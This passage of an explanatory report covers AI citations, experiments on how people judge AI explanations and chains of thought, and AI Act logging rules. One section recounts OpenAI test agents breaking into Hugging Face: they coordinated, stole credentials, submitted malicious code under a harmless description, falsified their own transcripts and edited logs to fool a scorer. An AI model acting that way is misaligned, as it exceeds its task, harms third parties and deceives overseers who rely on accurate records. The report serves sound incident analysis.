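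Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate and that "people can dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It announced an appeal but then settled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. On 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning in a case about a doctor. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, had attributed another man's criminal case to him. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that the news articles AI Mode linked to never named the doctor.

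In June, a Berlin court took a different view and treated an AI Overview as a new form of search result, although the summary in that case had accurately repeated what other sites said. Germany's highest civil court may have to settle the matter. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

### How often people open the links

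Links help readers check an answer only if they open them, and few do. The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. Bonk also gives a figure of about 1%. People in the Pew study clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

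Some of the 99% of readers who didn't check may have had good reason not to. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours may reasonably see no need, and others may recognise the answer. But when so few readers check, it is hard to rely on them to catch false summaries. Experiments have found higher but still low rates of checking. In a study by Kim and colleagues (2025), participants opened at least one source in 22% to 28% of cases.

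### Putting the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried making the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people recruited online to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, taken mostly from professional fact-checking sites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw whether the system had judged the claim true or false and how certain it was, and they could click to reveal the two documents it had based its verdict on without leaving the page.

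The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong, and so that each participant saw both correct and incorrect verdicts with high and low certainty. They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- **Verdict explanation.** The system gave reasons for its verdict, with quotations or summaries from the documents.
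- **Uncertainty explanation.** The system described which agreements and conflicts in the documents had made it more or less certain.
- **No explanation.** The system only restated its verdict and its certainty.

In an early trial, volunteers who had to decide whether each claim was true mostly read the documents and ignored the AI system. Warren and colleagues therefore changed the question for the main experiment, asking participants whether they would use the system's verdict or do more research. Participants had five minutes for each claim.

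Explanations made little difference to what people decided:

| Condition | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. If using a correct verdict and declining an incorrect one both count as right, they made the right decision about 69% of the time, and between 68% and 70% of the time in every condition. Accepting every verdict would have been right 50% of the time. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because someone who declined a correct verdict may have wanted more information.

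The system's stated certainty had a clearer effect. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Since half of the verdicts at each level were wrong, the certainty score did not help them decide which to accept.

Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. When asked what they based each decision on, participants named the documents 67.8% of the time, the explanation 51.8%, the verdict 41.1% and the certainty score 31.0%. People who trusted the system less reported using the documents more, although the relationship was fairly weak. Participants who saw a written explanation were less likely to open every document, perhaps because they found the explanation sufficient.

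Some participants used the two together. One wrote that the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Spotting such errors could help a reader reject a bad argument even if the explanation did not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The model began its verdict explanations by naming the evidence with "the most impact" on the verdict, but it wrote them on request, and nobody had measured that impact by removing the evidence.

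Warren and colleagues conclude that accessible evidence has powerful effects on decision support. Their experiment shows that people will open documents when it is easy to do so, but it can't show that the documents improved their decisions, because every group had them. The setting may also have encouraged people to look, since participants knew they were evaluating an AI system and were being paid for about half an hour's work. Even then, they accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with retrieved passages more directly.

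Warren and colleagues also removed the publishers' names from the documents and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants said they found it hard to trust the documents without knowing where they came from. Some tried to guess the source from the style, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could exploit such habits by selecting evidence that favours one side, and that readers may find this harder to notice in documents longer than those in the study.

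## Can an AI agent's decision be reconstructed from its records?

A citation lets a reader compare one answer with one document. A lender could also hand a whole application to an AI agent, which takes many steps before anyone sees a result. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a request for the applicant's credit file. The software carries it out (a tool call) and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next instruction.

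An agent handling a loan might fetch the credit file, check the applicant's income with a payroll service, search the policy manual, run the scoring model and draft a refusal for an officer to approve. If the payroll service returned the income of someone else with the same name, every later step could be sensible and the refusal would still be wrong. To find the error, someone has to trace the refusal back through the steps to the income check.

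The payroll service, the scoring model, the language model and the officer may belong to four different organisations. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

### What the record has to contain

Someone who wants to follow the chain later needs at least the following:

| Record | What it can settle in the loan case |
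|---|---|
| Inputs, including instructions and retrieved documents | Whether the officer's remark was in the file |
| Model version | Whether the model available today is the one that made the decision |
| Settings, such as thresholds and permitted tools | Whether a score of 0.8 was too high on that day |
| Model outputs at every step | When the agent first proposed a refusal |
| Tool calls and their results | Whose income the payroll service returned |
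| Human approvals | Who approved the refusal, and what she had seen |
| Times | Whether she approved it before or after a correction arrived |

Many companies keep much less than this. According to Piernot, software that connects a business to an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the output. With a log like that, the lender could show the application and the refusal, but not which step went wrong.

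### Why running the agent again can give a different result

If the record has gaps, the lender might try submitting the same application again. The agent may then reach a different decision, partly because language models usually choose their words at random. The model gives each possible next word a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities,

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

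where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose only "refuse" and "approve" are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "refuse" 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. A second run that ends in approval therefore doesn't show that the record of the first is false.

If each of an agent's 20 steps has a 95% chance of coming out the same way when rerun, the whole chain will repeat only 36% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring word, but rounding differences between computers can still change the choice when two words are nearly tied.

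The model may also have changed. Suppliers update or replace the models they host, so a system that a lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The agent's surroundings change too. The credit bureau may have corrected the applicant's file since the refusal, and once the agent has sent a letter, it can't return to the situation in which it decided to send it.

For these reasons, a lender that wants to know what happened should read the stored outputs and tool results instead of generating new ones. New runs are still useful for testing whether the officer's remark changed the recommendation. With an agent, that test requires the original model and a record complete enough to restore the agent's state just before it made the recommendation.

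### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require some logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Explaining a particular decision to the person affected isn't one of these purposes, and the Act covers it separately in Article 86.

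As FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) explains, Article 12 requires logs for biometric identification to include the periods of use, the reference databases consulted and the identities of the people who verified the results. It doesn't specify that a credit system's log must contain the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model version.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it, to keep the logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, in this case the lender. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so a lender need not keep logs that exist only on its supplier's computers. The logs must be kept for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.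 Unless a longer period applies, an applicant who complains nine months after a refusal may find that the log has been deleted.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own decision that technical standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates.

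### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

A recent investigation shows how much people can learn from unusually full records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

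At first, neither company knew that the other held records of the same incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs in its own records. Its technical report says that on 27 June OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it.

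Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments.

During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check of who had written a sample of messages suggested that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then provided every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

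To test whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the set for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93 messages and probably identified the author of six more. They estimate that the set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments crashed and restarted from an earlier state.

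The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out who had influenced whom. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spread the steps in between evenly:

t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times and t is the estimated time of step k out of n. In a test that hid known times and estimated them, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse.

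### When the agent can alter the log

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false tool results that agents had planted. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait. The transcript instead shows "SPOOFTEST" and no wait, because the agent had arranged for a different command to run in place of the recorded one.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they did this to fool an automatic scorer, not people. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI was not running such a check.

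All the falsified results the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were still visible. Agents also edited some log files they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate record, and the investigators found no sign that any agent had changed earlier entries in that record. They can't rule out subtler tampering, which might leave no trace in a transcript. A log is therefore much better evidence for an auditor if the agent couldn't write to it.

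Similar caution applies to what the investigators looked for and didn't find. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of any sign of bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't prove that "nothing left the environment".

### Asking a model to read the records

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

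The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

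GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also used language models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events. This may be unavoidable with records of this size, but readers of the final report are relying on one model's analysis of what other models did.

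### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face and the METR investigators interpreted the agents' motives differently. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs in a computing environment the agents had used, and it inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

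Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
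| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent looking for answers might well download the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer.

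Other evidence supports their reading. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as answers, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They still wanted a way to make a calculated code look legitimate, and knowing how the scorer worked would have helped. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they kept looking when they already had the answers, because the reason was their mistaken belief about the scorer.

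People at Hugging Face also inferred the agent's intentions from individual commands. Fortune (2026) quotes Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because every destructive command it sent to the cloud service included an option to simulate the action without carrying it out. The log can show that the option was there, but not why. Caution is one possible reason, but an attacker can also use simulated commands to find out what it has permission to do.

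Even with the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. They also couldn't tell how far the agents had treated one another's messages as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which might explain why so many joined in, but the investigation's terms did not cover training.

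People can establish what an agent did from a log that the agent could not alter, but they still have to infer why, even when the agent wrote down a reason. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcript shows that it wrote this and carried on, but not whether it did so because the task was impossible, because other agents were doing the same, or because of something it never mentioned.

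New runs without the other agents' messages could have helped to settle this, but the METR investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. A lender whose supplier has replaced the model would have the same problem. It could use a good log to prove that the agent had read the officer's remark before recommending a refusal, but it could no longer test whether the agent would have recommended a refusal without the remark.

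## Can non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanation?

Most people who use an AI system can't rerun it or read its logs. A newly hired loan officer, or someone who asks a chatbot a legal question, usually has only the answer and the explanation that comes with it. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a system's wrong output. An explanation might reduce overreliance by exposing a mistake, or increase it by making the mistake sound reasonable. Experimenters have found both effects.

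### When an explanation settles the question

Fok and Weld set a demanding standard for success, complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They argue that explanations can achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the system's answer, as in their maze example, where anyone can trace the highlighted path.

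In one of their examples, an AI system sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

so even a very poor system makes her slightly better. If its explanations were equally convincing for right and wrong answers, she would accept many wrong ones and could easily end up below 80%.

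Two explanations can look alike even though only one lets the reader check the answer. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and a program answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the biography can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose another program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. Those words praise the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The reader can't tell from the highlighted words whether the classification is right, so she has to read the whole review, as she would have without the program.

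Fok and Weld describe two ways explanations of the second kind fail. The system may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as it does here. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, in which case the reader may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and people using the system did not outperform both people alone and the system alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people using the system outperformed both. In the other three, they outperformed both without verification, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which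 explanations allowed verification. They also make a testable prediction. If a program has to choose the nearest of three exits from a maze, showing the path to its choice should not help people much, but showing the shortest path to each exit should.

Overreliance is hard to define for loan decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, which the system rates as equally unlikely to end in default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who approved both relied on the system appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, although she had no way to tell them apart. They would rather judge her strategy, which they consider sound if she follows the system whenever it is likely to do better than she would. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by choosing questions with known answers.

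### Highlighted words and highlighted paths

Results were discouraging even before chatbots became common. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied people who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether or not it was right, and were no more useful than a display of its confidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Fok and Weld cite this experiment as evidence that people don't make significantly better decisions with a readable model than with an opaque one that comes with a separate explanation.

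Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had more success with mazes. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on the AI in the harder mazes, where tracing a path takes much less work than finding one. People also relied less on wrong answers when the stakes were higher. Some overreliance may therefore come from a reasonable reluctance to spend effort for a small reward, and explanations that make answers easier to check could reduce it.

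Mazes are unusual, though, because even a hard maze has a clear answer for anyone who works at it long enough. Other decisions are hard because several answers are plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple model's prediction appeared above each text. For 97 participants, the text also had highlights on the words that LIME identified as counting most for and against the prediction.

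Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which can't be below 0.2 with five options. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% chose the same profession and 0.6 if only 52% did.

Each participant then saw 19 predictions, five of them wrong. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the wrong predictions less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to increase agreement slightly. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the wrong predictions, but not for how often people chose the right profession. With or without highlights, people at every level of difficulty agreed with the wrong predictions more often than people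 who saw no prediction.

The explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest fits Fok and Weld's theory. A reader of an easy biography already has a good idea of the answer and can see that the highlighted words don't outweigh the rest, but on a hard one she has nothing to compare them with. A borderline loan application is more like a hard biography than a hard maze. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one task and one kind of explanation, and paid a bonus of one penny for each correct answer. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about stakes, people with more to lose might have read more carefully.

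### Explanations written by language models

Highlights only point at evidence, while a language model can write a complete argument for its answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared such explanations with retrieved passages as an aid to fact-checking, in a small experiment with 16 people in each condition. The paper's title states the main result, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Explanations that added no useful information could still raise people's confidence in wrong answers.

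Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants treated contradictions in a response as a warning sign and looked for sources. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model. They prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so they could control whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

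Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers. People relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if it had no explanation.

A contradiction is one of the few faults a reader can find without knowing the subject. One question in the first study was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. If an explanation gave Paris three Games and Tokyo two, then concluded that Tokyo had hosted more, any reader could see that something was wrong. But the absence of a contradiction doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a consistent explanation can still have both numbers wrong.

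When a response included either an explanation or sources, people were also more confident in their own answers, thought the response was better justified, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. These effects could discourage further checking.

People can be more diligent when the evidence is easy to reach, as Warren and colleagues' participants were when the documents were one click away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that those participants found the written explanations most useful when the system was right or very certain.

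### Reading the model's reasoning

Some models also let users read the chain of thought that came before the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can follow the subject but can't solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

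| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

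Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, because they increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this for the argument written afterwards, but not for the full chain of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, the chain of thought raised correct judgments from 46.7% to 58.9%. The benefit is modest, since guessing would be right half the time, and the sample was small.

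People's opinion of the chain of thought was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found it helpful for understanding how the system reached its answer, and 35.6% when they did not. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. A chain of thought that seemed unhelpful often came with a wrong answer. People rated the argument written afterwards as helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought, although that argument was not a record of how the model had reached the answer.

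The layout of the reasoning also matters. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and planted one error in some of them. They showed the solutions to 50 people recruited in university classes. The results for four of the formats were:

| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
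|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People slightly preferred the format with a plan, but were much better at finding errors in plain steps. A developer who chose a format by asking users which they liked might well choose one that makes errors harder to find. The percentages are rough because each person searched for errors in each format only once. The solutions also averaged only about four steps, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a visual tool built to point out errors in long reasoning, but one user said finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

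People also find some errors much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed each of 800 people one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. In some chains, they had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of people said yes when it had a contradiction, 66.3% when it had an invented detail and 39.4% when it was missing a step. When the researchers had planted no error, 15.5% said yes.

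A confident tone reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but it hardly changed how much they said they trusted the system. People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. This may be partly because the questions were moral ones, where a reader has an opinion but often can't prove the verdict wrong.

Omissions were also the most common fault in the chains of thought that Park and colleagues collected from real models. This is a problem for the refused applicant if the model's reasoning left out the officer's remark.

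Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons. They think that text resembling human reasoning leads people to see a mind behind it and, if that mind seems superior, to defer to it. They did not test this in an experiment. Other researchers' experiments support their worry about deference, but the results from Lim and colleagues also suggest that removing the reasoning would make it harder for people to find mistakes.

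### Scoring a justification by whether it exposes errors

Developers routinely publish how often their models are right, but not how often people can tell when the models are wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called error verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing any reasons. Then the same reader, or a different one, judges it with the model's justification, which may be a chain of thought or an explanation.

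The answer can be right or wrong, and the first verdict can be to accept or reject it, which gives four cells. Within each cell, Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of verdicts that are correct once the reader has the justification. The balanced score is the average of the four shares:

(FP + TN + FN + TP) / 4

The last column of this table gives the shares for a second reader who accepts every answer:

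| Cell | Answer | First verdict | Share correct if the second reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accept | 0 |
| TN | Wrong | Reject | 0 |
| FN | Right | Reject | 1 |
| TP | Right | Accept | 1 |

If the model is right on 90 questions out of 100, this reader's verdicts are 90% correct, although she catches none of its errors. Her balanced score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. Someone who ignores the justification and repeats her first verdict also scores 0.5, because she gets the TN and TP cells right and the other two wrong. To score higher, a reader has to reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones, and correct some of her first verdicts.

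Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as readers instead of people. They scored seven models on 200 questions from each of five tests. The results for the two maths tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH500 (competition problems), were:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K score | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
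| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

On school arithmetic, the four more accurate models all have lower scores than the three small ones. Zhu and colleagues report the same trend on all five tests, but Llama4-Maverick is an exception on the competition problems, where it is among the more accurate models and has the highest score. Most of the drop in score comes from cases where the model's answer was wrong. Readers who had first accepted a wrong arithmetic answer from DeepSeek-V3 rejected it after seeing the justification only 7.3% of the time.

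One interpretation is that better models write more convincing justifications for their mistakes. But better models also tend to fail on harder questions, where a reader would struggle to catch the mistake whatever the justification. There are also very few mistakes to study. A model that is 98% accurate gets about four of 200 questions wrong, and these determine half of its score.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two of the small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through several stages of training. In their tables, the finished models scored higher than the untrained ones on all four tests, though the researchers write that the score changed little while accuracy rose. On arithmetic, Tulu's score rose from 0.737 to 0.839, while its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 88.2%. Most of the improvement came when the developers trained the models on example answers. The arithmetic score then fell a little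 after training on preferences between answers. Small changes may not mean much, since the same finished Tulu model scores 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on arithmetic in different tables.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition problems, to check whether language models are a fair substitute for people. The students had passed a maths and reading test, and each judged eight answers with a justification and eight others without one. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The gap is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that the justifications did any harm. The justifications seem to have done little good for these students, but they could already work out most of the answers, so the result is weak evidence about people who couldn't.

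The model readers agreed only moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may also miss the same kinds of errors as people. When Park and colleagues gave their altered chains of thought to language models, the models caught contradictions and inventions well but often missed omissions. But a language model can check every line of a justification without getting tired or bored, so it could find errors in lines that most people would skip.

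Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal language and simpler language all lowered the scores on arithmetic and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the model sound unsure when it was least confident hardly helped, because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Two methods did raise the scores:

- **Reflect and rephrase.** A language model compares the response with several other responses to the same question. It then rewrites the justification to point out steps where they disagree. This raised scores on the maths tests by between 0.024 and 0.083.
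- **Oracle rephrase.** A language model lists the factual claims in the justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then adds a visible note to each doubtful claim. This raised scores on two tests of factual knowledge by between 0.026 and 0.086.

Unlike the changes of style, both methods add information that the original justification lacked. The gains were modest but appeared in every comparison. On competition problems, reflect and rephrase made readers better at catching Llama3.1-8B's errors, but also slightly more likely to reject its right answers. With oracle rephrase, the reader is mostly trusting a second AI system's verdict. Zhu and colleagues tested both methods only with model readers, so nobody yet knows whether the notes would help people.

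### Getting people to check

A lender could change how its officers use the explanation instead of improving the explanation itself. One way, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think about a case before they can rely on the system, for example by having them decide before they see its advice. The idea is that someone who reads the system's argument first may never form an independent view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures can reduce overreliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they require more effort, and Fok and Weld add that people may take longer and be less satisfied.

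Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and an officer accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She makes the right choice 60% of the time. A new procedure makes her more suspicious of every answer, so she now accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance has fallen by a third, but she still makes the right choice 60% of the time. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several measures on people using language models. The measures reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the model only when it was right.

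Giving people arguments for and against an answer is a more promising way to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9% against 54.2%) and more right ones (67.7% against 60.4%) than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues say that no other condition improved both figures, but in their data the summary of the chain of thought also did, by less. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Overall, people who saw both sides made no more correct judgments than people who read the full chain of thought.

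Fok and Weld describe a more radical approach, in which the system makes no recommendation. It presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the person to choose. She then has no recommendation to accept without thinking, but she still has to be able to weigh the evidence.

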